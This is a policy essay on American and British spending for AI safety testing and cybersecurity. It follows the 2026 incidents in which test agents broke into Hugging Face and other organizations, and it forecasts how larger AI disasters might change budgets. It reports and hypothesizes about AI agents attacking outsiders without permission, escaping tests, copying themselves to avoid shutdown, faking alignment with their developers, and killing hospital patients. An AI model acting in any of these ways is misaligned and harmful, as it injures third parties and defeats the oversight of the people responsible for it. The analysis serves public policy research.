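In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The release of ChatGPT may not be the only reason for the decision, because OpenAI had released a much stronger model, GPT-4, weeks earlier.

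The United States set up a similar institute in 2023, but Congress first funded it in March 2024, 16 months after ChatGPT appeared. The institute received $10 million for each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

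Even the $10 million was not guaranteed. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but only "up to" $10 million of that for the centre.

CAISI's budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, so it spends about 40 times as much per person. The real gap is probably smaller, because American defence and intelligence agencies may do some of their own testing without publishing the cost.

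Britain's parliamentary system helps explain why it moved first, but not why the American sum stayed the same for three years while AI systems improved quickly. No visible harm occurred in that time, and CAISI was one small office in an agency with many other duties, much as the asteroid search had been at NASA.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks with little human help. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had set up wrongly, according to the Anadolu Agency. Another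 incident that year involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

These incidents did little damage compared with a flood or a nuclear accident, and officials already knew that AI could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In May, according to ExecutiveGov, Anthropic showed members of the House homeland security committee its Mythos model doing this. The July attack added evidence that a leading company could lose control of its own agents, which then attacked an outsider. Because the attack provided new information as well as a vivid example, it could reasonably have changed how much governments were willing to spend.

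### Statements and investigations

Politicians responded first with statements because these cost nothing. On July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House science committee hearing that the attack "just underscores the urgency" of the centre's work. He was already sponsoring a bill to make the centre permanent.

In September President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and they signed a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies will presumably pay for these, as American nuclear operators paid for their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. By November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had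 set up a Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred term for AI, and had commissioned a report on the risks from his science advisers.

In August, members of Congress also asked why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Five Democrats asked GAO to examine staff losses at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps power companies, hospitals and water systems protect theirs.

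Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies over the hacks, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. When an AI system malfunctions, its members intend to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress.

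Public attention to AI was high during the elections. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice of candidates. But the question combined the two subjects, and many people object to data centres because of the electricity and water they use, so the poll cannot show how many voters were worried about runaway agents.

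### Bills that would need money

Much of the government action that looks like a response to the July attack came before it. In May, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies from the United States and four allies published guidance on securing AI agents. In June, the president ordered agencies to develop a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The same month, CISA told federal agencies to fix their most dangerous software flaws first, because AI was shortening the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on unpatched systems.

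The bills that members introduced in November are easier to connect with the incidents. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would replace the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with the option of another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The law's effect would therefore depend on the agency having enough testers, and the bill cannot itself guarantee the money for them.

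House Republicans introduced four other bills on AI and cybersecurity. One, from Morgan Luttrell of Texas, would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks involving AI. The board could recommend changes but not issue or enforce rules. Another would set up a trial programme to bring AI specialists from universities, companies and national laboratories into CISA. These bills would give more work to an agency that has lost about a third of its staff.

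### CAISSI's budget

The White House had asked for more money for CAISSI before the July attack. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation dated June 16, shows that NIST's request for 2027 would raise the centre's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. The $11.0 million is $1 million more than Congress allocated, and the slides do not explain the difference. NIST's main reason for the increase was to speed up American innovation and help American companies dominate the world market. It also mentioned testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysing Chinese models.

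The increase was unusual because the same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 percent overall. NASA's 2011 request for the asteroid search similarly rose when the programme suited another of the administration's aims. If Congress eventually gives CAISSI $28 million, the attack on Hugging Face may have helped persuade Congress to approve the request, but it was not the reason the request was made.

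Members of Congress had also asked for more. In April a group of them urged House appropriators to fully fund the centre's work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)). On June 25 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

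After the attack, Obernolte repeated at the July 22 hearing that the right figure would be close to $100 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already said she would have supported the amendment. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse a figure. He said the government struggled to hire people who could earn far more in industry. By August, OpenAI, whose agents had caused the attack, had also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

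So when the attack happened, there was already a proposal with a Republican sponsor, Democratic support and some sympathy in the White House. But nobody in charge of the centre had the standing to press for it. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director. In November the Associated Press reported that White House officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report to them informally. Critics feared political pressure on its findings, while others thought closer ties to the president might bring more money. CAISSI's annual budget was still $10 million.

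### CISA's cuts and the Senate's increase

The White House proposed cutting the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) by about $700 million and eliminating some 900 jobs, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*. The White House accused the agency of taking part in censorship. Trump's quarrel with CISA dates from 2020, when its director called that year's presidential election the most secure in American history.

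In June the House Appropriations Committee approved a smaller cut of about 10 percent (Maui Now's *Case votes against DHS spending bill* (2026)). Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who chairs the subcommittee that wrote the bill, said that CISA had "strayed from the authority given to it by Congress" and that his members had removed duplicate contracts and positions (*Amodei Remarks at FY27 Homeland Security Bill Subcommittee Markup*).

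In May, before the attack, Republican Don Bacon of Nebraska and Democrat James Walkinshaw of Virginia had already called for Congress to expand CISA because AI was making cyberattacks easier (MeriTalk, *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*). On July 29, after the attack, Politico reported that more Republicans in Congress were moving to restore the agency's funding and staff. They included Luttrell and Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who had earlier voted against funding it. Raw Story's *GOP rushes to save election security agency gutted by Trump* (2026), which summarizes the Politico report, doesn't include an amount.

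The clearest proposal for more money came on November 12, when Senate appropriators released their homeland security bill for 2027. It would give CISA about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026. More than $60 million would go to hiring for critical posts. If each post cost $200,000 a year, $60 million would pay for 300 people, less than a third of the roughly 1,000 who have left since January 2025. At least $5 million, or about 0.2 percent of the agency's proposed budget, would pay for security testing that uses AI, partly to help civilian agencies protect their own AI systems. This is the part most directly connected with the 2026 incidents.

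The Senate's bill provided about $340 million more than the House committee's. The attack may not explain the difference, even though the House committee acted a month before it and the Senate appropriators four months after. The two chambers often disagree, and the Senate appropriators also rejected deep White House cuts that had nothing to do with AI, such as those to NASA's science programmes. The 3 percent increase for CISA is small enough that they might have proposed it without the attack.

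The table separates the sums Congress has enacted from those that officials or members have only proposed.

| Money | Sum | Status | Before or after the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, 2024 to 2026 | $10 million a year | Enacted | Before |
| CAISSI, White House request for 2027 | $28 million | Proposed | Before |
| CAISSI, Obernolte's bill | $20 million a year | Approved by a House committee | Before |
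| CAISSI, Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn | Before |
| CISA, 2026 | About $2.6 billion | Enacted | Before |
| CISA, White House request for 2027 | About $700 million less than 2026 | Proposed | Before |
| CISA, House bill for 2027 | About 10 percent less than 2026 | Approved by a House committee | Before |
| CISA, Senate bill for 2027 | About $2.68 billion | Proposed | After |
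| Both offices, October 1 to December 11, 2026 | Roughly 2026 levels | Enacted | After |

### A budget frozen at last year's level

The last row of the table shows the only money enacted after the attack. Congress had not finished its spending bills for the year that began on October 1, so it passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running at roughly the previous year's level. The Senate approved it on August 8 by 90 votes to 6, the House later approved it by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on September 2, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline*. The vote took place less than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Members who wanted more money for CAISSI or CISA evidently did not hold up the law to get it, but a continuing resolution exists mainly to avoid such arguments.

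By late November the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Patty Murray, the Washington Democrat due to chair the Senate Appropriations Committee, wanted another temporary spending law so that the new majority could decide the final amounts. Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Negotiations were deadlocked over defence and the war with Iran, so the money for AI testing depended on disputes about much larger sums.

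A temporary funding law can include exceptions for programmes that need more. Around the beginning of December, the White House sent Congress its list of exceptions and asked for the next resolution to run until March 31, 2027. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes exceptions including $2 billion more for returning astronauts to the Moon, $5 billion for missile defence and over $20 billion for submarines, but mentions none for CAISSI or CISA. If Congress agrees to those terms and adds nothing, both offices will stay at about their old funding level through the first half of the fiscal year, until more than eight months after the attack.

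In mid-November of the same year, a technical failure stopped flights across the United States. Within about a week Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, had asked Congress for $50.1 billion in emergency funds to rebuild the air traffic control system, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). He was ready because he had presented a plan to replace the system in 2025. The request may still fail, since members of both parties were sceptical and demanded to know the cause before approving anything. But unlike the AI incidents, the flight stoppage had a cabinet secretary who wanted the money and passengers who had felt the harm.

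### The money for using AI

On July 22, at the hearing where Obernolte spoke about the Hugging Face attack, Kratsios also announced that the government would spend $5 billion on using AI in scientific research. The money is for the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Energy Department that the White House launched the previous November. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counts 278 projects, an average of about $18 million each, which is more than CAISSI receives in a year.

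The total is 500 times CAISI's annual budget, but the $5 billion may cover several years, and Congress did not vote for it as a single sum. Agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation are to provide it from their own budgets while total federal research funding falls (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The White House wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027 (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). So some of the money for Genesis probably replaces other research, and the net increase is much smaller than $5 billion. The two budgets would also differ because research projects need expensive computers and laboratories, whereas a testing centre mainly needs skilled people.

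The Genesis Mission, which no incident prompted, nevertheless shows how quickly the government can find money for AI when the White House wants to. Officials could fund it from existing research accounts, as ozone scientists had drawn on NASA's in 1986, without waiting for a new appropriation from Congress. In March alone the Energy Department offered $293 million for Genesis projects, enough to run CAISSI for 29 years at its present budget. The administration could in principle have looked for safety testing money in the same accounts, subject to the limits on moving funds, but there is little sign that it tried.

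### Other countries and the next request

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Washington. The British institute remains the largest known example of public spending after an AI shock, but the government created it years before the 2026 incidents. It is much less clear whether Britain, Australia, the European Union or China has approved new money since July. Australia had a more direct reason than most to do so, because one of the incidents involved a government service. But money to protect the Medicare portal would probably appear in a general cybersecurity or health budget, where outsiders could not easily connect it to AI.

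It is too early to conclude that the July attack had no effect on American spending, because the 2027 budget request was already with Congress when the agents broke into Hugging Face. The 2028 request, due in February 2027, will be the first that officials could prepare with the attack in mind, as the 2015 request was for the Chelyabinsk meteor. A request for well over $28 million for CAISSI would be the first good evidence that the attack itself had affected the budget.

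## What a larger AI event might do to public spending

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did little damage, and by early December Congress had not enacted new funding for AI testing in response. Many people who worry about AI expect a worse event to change that. Any claim about what such an event would do is a forecast, because none has happened and there are few past cases to compare it with.

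### The dispute over warning shots

Governments find it hard to pay for dangers that nobody has seen, so a warning shot could plausibly bring action. After a visible failure, politicians can say they are responding to an event instead of a prediction. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, and the Soviet coup led to the Nunn–Lugar law within four months.

The July attack changed some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer had read about the danger for years and found some of the arguments convincing, but remained sceptical deep down that a catastrophe was plausible in the next few years until the agents attacked. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* makes a similar point about its writer, who knew that eating pizza several times a week was unhealthy but changed the habit only after seeing a number on a blood test.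 Both writers already knew the argument when the evidence came, but a legislator who had never heard the argument for AI risk might see the attack as an ordinary hacking story.

Warning shots may also be more likely than early writers on AI safety thought. They often assumed that a dangerous system would seem harmless until it was strong enough to win. But companies now replace their models every few months, so a model that expected to be replaced might act before then and fail. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so a model might overestimate its chances of winning.

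Even an AI disaster might not persuade people who are sceptical of AI risk. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI. The sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe on the largest scale at about 0.1 percent. They would raise this to only 0.25 percent after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, but to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

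Some campaigners have said they hope for a warning shot. Others who want to pause AI development call this callous and doubt that a warning shot would work. Suppose an AI system that runs hospital equipment decides that intensive-care patients would be better off dead and kills several thousand of them. Each hospital would investigate its own deaths, and they might blame different causes, such as a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation. People would recognize the event as a warning only if somebody had already explained the danger to them, so campaigners have to explain it whether or not they expect an event.

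Another objection to hoping for a shock is that good policy needs many decisions to be right at once, and a shock is more likely to disrupt good decisions than to correct bad ones. This is a serious concern for international agreements. It matters less for American AI testing, where a shock could do little damage because the budget is only $10 million a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone, expect governments to respond badly or not at all to an AI disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any disaster people survive must come from a fairly weak system, so it might not turn anyone against building stronger ones. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, AI companies could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend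 against the next one.

Their main evidence is COVID-19. Experts had warned for years about careless laboratories and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists still dispute whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic, and stopping the riskiest experiments would have cost little. Yet in August 2025 these experiments continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them.

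*If Anyone Builds It* describes one way a small disaster could bring a strong response. After September 11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban the most powerful AI could use a minor accident in the same way. This fits Kingdon's theory, but the response would then depend on whose plan was ready and might have little to do with the cause of the accident.

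A different argument is that all the usual comparisons are wrong because a single AI incident could kill everyone, including the people who set budgets. Politicians could safely wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident before acting. If they understood that AI threatened their own lives, they would treat it like a possible war, which governments prepare for without waiting for an attack. Governments also understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

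The asteroid budget counts against this argument. A large impact would kill politicians too, yet in the mid-1990s NASA spent at most $1.5 million a year looking for the objects that could cause one. For the argument to hold, legislators would have to believe that an AI catastrophe was far more likely than an impact, and a warning shot is supposed to be what persuades them. The nuclear example shows that a danger can attract money before any disaster, but the governments that first understood the new weapons hurried to build them instead of spending the money on prevention.

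### Eight tests for an event

Researchers who want an immediate halt to the most advanced AI work proposed eight criteria in 2026 for judging whether an event would lead to effective action:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible enough to expect.
- **Timely:** it comes while prevention is still possible.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
- **Sudden:** people experience it as a single moment.
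- **Unexpected:** it goes well beyond what they thought plausible.
- **Attribution:** they believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- **Backlash:** it turns them against further AI development.
- **Response availability:** a worked-out policy exists and has well-placed supporters.

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but hard to trace. A pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The company whose model was used might have a record of the conversation, but it might also have deleted that record or prefer to hide it, and a careful culprit would spread the work over several accounts. Scientists would use AI to fight the disease, so the pandemic could become a reason to build more AI. The researchers also feared that a severe pandemic would leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing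 it.

Military uses do little better on these criteria. About 80,000 American personnel use Maven, a system that helps find targets. Image recognition made targeting ten times as fast, and language models have since made it five times faster again. Much of this work is secret, it arrived gradually, and officers see its benefits more clearly than its dangers. Pictures of armed robots confronting a crowd would frighten people, but they might blame the police or the robots' manufacturer instead of AI companies. Ukraine credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30 percent, which gives other armies a reason to want them. A sudden improvement in drone software might alarm governments that lacked it, but they would probably respond by trying to catch up.

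An attack on essential services comes closest to meeting the criteria. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company stopped its pipeline, drivers rushed to buy petrol, and the White House became involved. A 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security world. Interrupting daily life seems to matter more than technical damage. But people have heard warnings about such attacks for years, so only an unusually severe one would surprise them. Backlash is also doubtful, because AI companies can argue that the same abilities are crucial for defence, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it disclosed that attackers had misused its Claude model.

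The researchers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that brings an adequate response. But they were asking what would stop AI development, and funding prevention is a smaller step. NIST justified its request for a larger testing budget mainly by saying it would help American companies, so a government enthusiastic about AI can still pay to test it. Response availability is probably the most important criterion for public spending, but the researchers left it out of their comparison because it hardly depends on the kind of event.

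### Which past case an AI event would resemble

Past cases suggest that different kinds of event would lead to different amounts of spending. Each forecast in the table is based on one earlier shock, so it is a guess about the direction and rough size of the American response.

| AI event | Closest past case | What followed then | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reveal that a widely used model hides a dangerous ability | Ozone hole | About $10 million for flights, then a ban paid for mostly by companies | Tens of millions of dollars for research, with most later costs falling on developers |
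| A striking demonstration harms nobody at home | Shoemaker–Levy 9 | A plan within a year, $3 million a year after three years | Hearings and a report, but little money unless the White House wants it |
| An attack injures people or closes a service for a few days | Chelyabinsk | Hearings and later a small office, with no clear rise in spending | A new board or office, and some protection from cuts |
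| A developer loses control of a dangerous model, or someone steals it | Soviet collapse | Up to $400 million in transfers within four months | Hundreds of millions of dollars from defence accounts, approved quickly and spent slowly |

Measurements can reveal a hidden danger only if someone is taking them. The British Antarctic Survey had almost thirty years of ozone readings when Shanklin compared them. With AI, the developers do much of the testing, and CAISSI stopped publishing its safety reports in 2026. Experts would also have to agree on what a result meant. *If Anyone Builds It* lists experiments in which Claude pretended to share its developers' aims. Some people had expected such a result to stop AI development, but experts argued about whether it was the behaviour they had feared.

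A demonstration could be drone software that defeats ten opponents at once, or a serious accident in another country. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly opened a window of attention in 2026, but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Its author heads a think tank and admits an interest in the subject. An expert's warning can fail similarly. In September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) objected that he had not explained what anyone should do about it. After the comet, by contrast, a congressional committee immediately asked for a survey that astronomers had already designed.

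Events that cause limited direct harm are probably the most common kind and the least likely to increase spending much. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, but it was not confirmed whether the attackers used AI. Even if the cause were clear, Congress might do little more than create the kind of investigation board that Morgan Luttrell had proposed for CISA.

The forecast for a lost or stolen model is the highest because defence officials have large budgets and would regard the model as a weapon. The attack on Hugging Face partly resembled this case, since the agents acted against an outsider without permission. A model that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be closer to the Soviet case. But the Pentagon could count warheads and move them by train to storage, whereas nobody may know how many copies of such a model exist, so money for securing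 it might arrive too late to be useful.

### A week without electricity

Suppose that in March 2028 an AI system shuts down part of the American power grid and leaves 20 million people without electricity for a week. If the blackout costs $100 per person per day, the damage is $14 billion. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and the blackout would meet that definition.

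Spending would depend first on what people believed had caused the blackout. Utilities might initially suspect broken equipment, and officials a foreign government. If investigators found weeks later that an AI agent had escaped from a company's test, people could still disagree about the lesson. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames the July attack on OpenAI's recklessness, comparing its tests to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. People who saw the blackout that way would probably want the company to pay. Those who blamed a foreign government would want better defences, and those who blamed the grid would want new equipment. Only people who saw a wider danger in AI would want to pay for testing it.

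Several proposals would be ready, including Obernolte's bill for the AI testing centre. CISA would have unfilled jobs, and utilities and equipment makers would probably have projects they wanted public money for. The power companies and the Energy Department, which oversees the security of energy supplies, have far more influence in Congress than CAISSI, which had only an acting director in late 2026.

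The budget calendar would also delay new money for CAISSI. The president's request for fiscal 2029 would have been due in February 2028, before the blackout, and the next request would cover the year starting in October 2029, 19 months after the blackout. Getting money sooner would require a supplemental appropriation or a transfer. Relief payments could go out quickly because the government already has a disaster fund, but CAISSI has no large account to draw on.

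Past spending suggests how much might go to preparedness. If the federal government paid a quarter of the damage, relief would cost $3.5 billion. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent about 6.4 percent as much on preparedness as on relief, according to Healy and Malhotra's figures, which here would mean about $224 million. The White House's 2022 request for pandemic preparedness, little of which Congress provided, was only 1.9 percent of COVID-19 relief. That share would be about $67 million. Most of either sum would probably go to the grid and cyber defence. A cautious forecast for AI testing is between nothing and a few tens of millions of dollars a year, with a higher figure more likely if Congress had already passed Obernolte's bill.

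How long the money lasted would depend on its form. A supplemental grant might pay for two years of work and then end. The centre could instead get its own budget line of $100 million a year, but if Congress never raised that figure and inflation ran at 3 percent a year, the money would buy about $74 million worth of testing after ten years, in first-year prices. New models can also do more, which gives testers more to check, so the budget could fall behind the work even if it kept up with inflation. The asteroid search did not have that problem, because each discovery left NASA with fewer objects to find.

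### When the money buys more AI

A shock that reveals a dangerous technology can lead governments to spend more on it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent much more on rockets and scientific education. A foreign demonstration of powerful AI would probably have a similar effect. The White House had already found $5 billion for the Genesis Mission without an incident to prompt it.

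Spending on AI for defence can still be useful. A utility is safer from criminals who use AI to find weaknesses in software if it finds and repairs those weaknesses first. It is unclear whether better AI would help attackers or defenders more, but there are some reasons to expect defenders to benefit. Vaccine research and screening of DNA orders could also reduce the harm from a pandemic that AI helped start.

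If the danger is an AI system that its developers cannot control, giving another powerful system authority over the power grid could add to the risk. One test of a purchase is whether it would still help if the defensive AI itself misbehaved. Repairing faulty software in a power station or installing a manual switch would still help, but an agent with permission to run the station would not.

A total for "AI security" spending after an event could be misleading. Suppose Congress approved $1 billion, with $700 million for military AI tools, $250 million for strengthening ordinary networks and $50 million for testing whether AI models were dangerous. Newspapers might report $1 billion for AI safety, although only 5 percent would fund that testing. Anyone assessing the response would need the separate budget lines.

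### Where the comparisons fail

Private companies own the most advanced AI models, hold many of the records needed to investigate an accident, and employ many of the experts. This weakens all four comparisons. The Soviet government owned its warheads, and public institutions had measured the ozone and were looking for asteroids. Private ownership also gives legislators a reason not to spend public money, since they can ask the companies to pay, as they did with CFCs. That may be fairer to taxpayers, but public testers need some money of their own to check what companies report.

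Investigators might also be unable to explain an AI accident. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and changed the spacecraft. If Anyone Builds It argues that AI developers can't do the same because they don't understand their systems well enough. Instead, they retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Not knowing the cause would make it harder to agree on rules, but it might help researchers get funding, as it did the ozone scientists.

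Rivalry between the United States and China may matter more than ownership. Nunn–Lugar depended on Moscow's willingness to accept help, but neither the American nor the Chinese government would readily let the other inspect its laboratories. A Chinese AI accident might instead lead Congress to spend more on competing with China.

China is at least preparing for AI accidents of its own. Zhang and colleagues report that its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Technical guidelines issued that September set out four levels of severity and cover everything from preparation to recovery. Zhang and colleagues say that measures to prevent a catastrophe are still underdeveloped, and having a plan does not mean the government has funded it. Still, two governments have more to discuss if both expect accidents.

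Under the rule for updating estimates described earlier, repeated small incidents should make people more worried, because each one is further evidence that accidents happen. But they may instead make people pay less attention. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that AI systems trying a little harder to escape will no longer be news. There are already signs of this, since each step towards armed robots, from police drones dropping tear gas to robots attacking trenches in Ukraine, has passed without a lasting public reaction.

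Yet in the research that DeLeo and colleagues cite, policy windows tended to open after experience with a problem had built up. Both patterns could be real if the public grows bored while specialists collect evidence and improve their proposals. A series of small AI incidents would then help only if somebody recorded them and a later event was large enough to bring back public attention.

### What could be ready beforehand

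New reporting rules may provide that record. Zhang and colleagues describe a California law that gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A European code of practice allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. In the blackout example, these deadlines would help only if the developer realized that its system was responsible. Investigators would also need the company's records of what its agents did.

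Governments and companies can also decide in advance what would justify action. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers announce which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model reaches a set threshold. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory has yellow lines for early warning and red lines for unacceptable risk, and crossing a red line can restrict further development or release. *Q&A*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes five levels of severity for a loss of control, so that policymakers know when to intervene.

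Congress could also use thresholds to release money. For example, it could let officials transfer $100 million from named defence and energy accounts once an independent board confirmed that an incident had reached an agreed level. Experience with Nunn–Lugar suggests that Congress should check that the accounts will have money available and make the authority last longer than two years, because the Pentagon lost the right to use $212 million when its first authority expired. However, officials may treat anything below a threshold as safe.

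CAISI also needs a costed plan, and Congress could ask for one now. The plan should set out how many models the centre would test each year, how many staff it would need, and how much it would have to pay them to leave industry. For comparison, Ashton Carter's study before Nunn–Lugar took six months.
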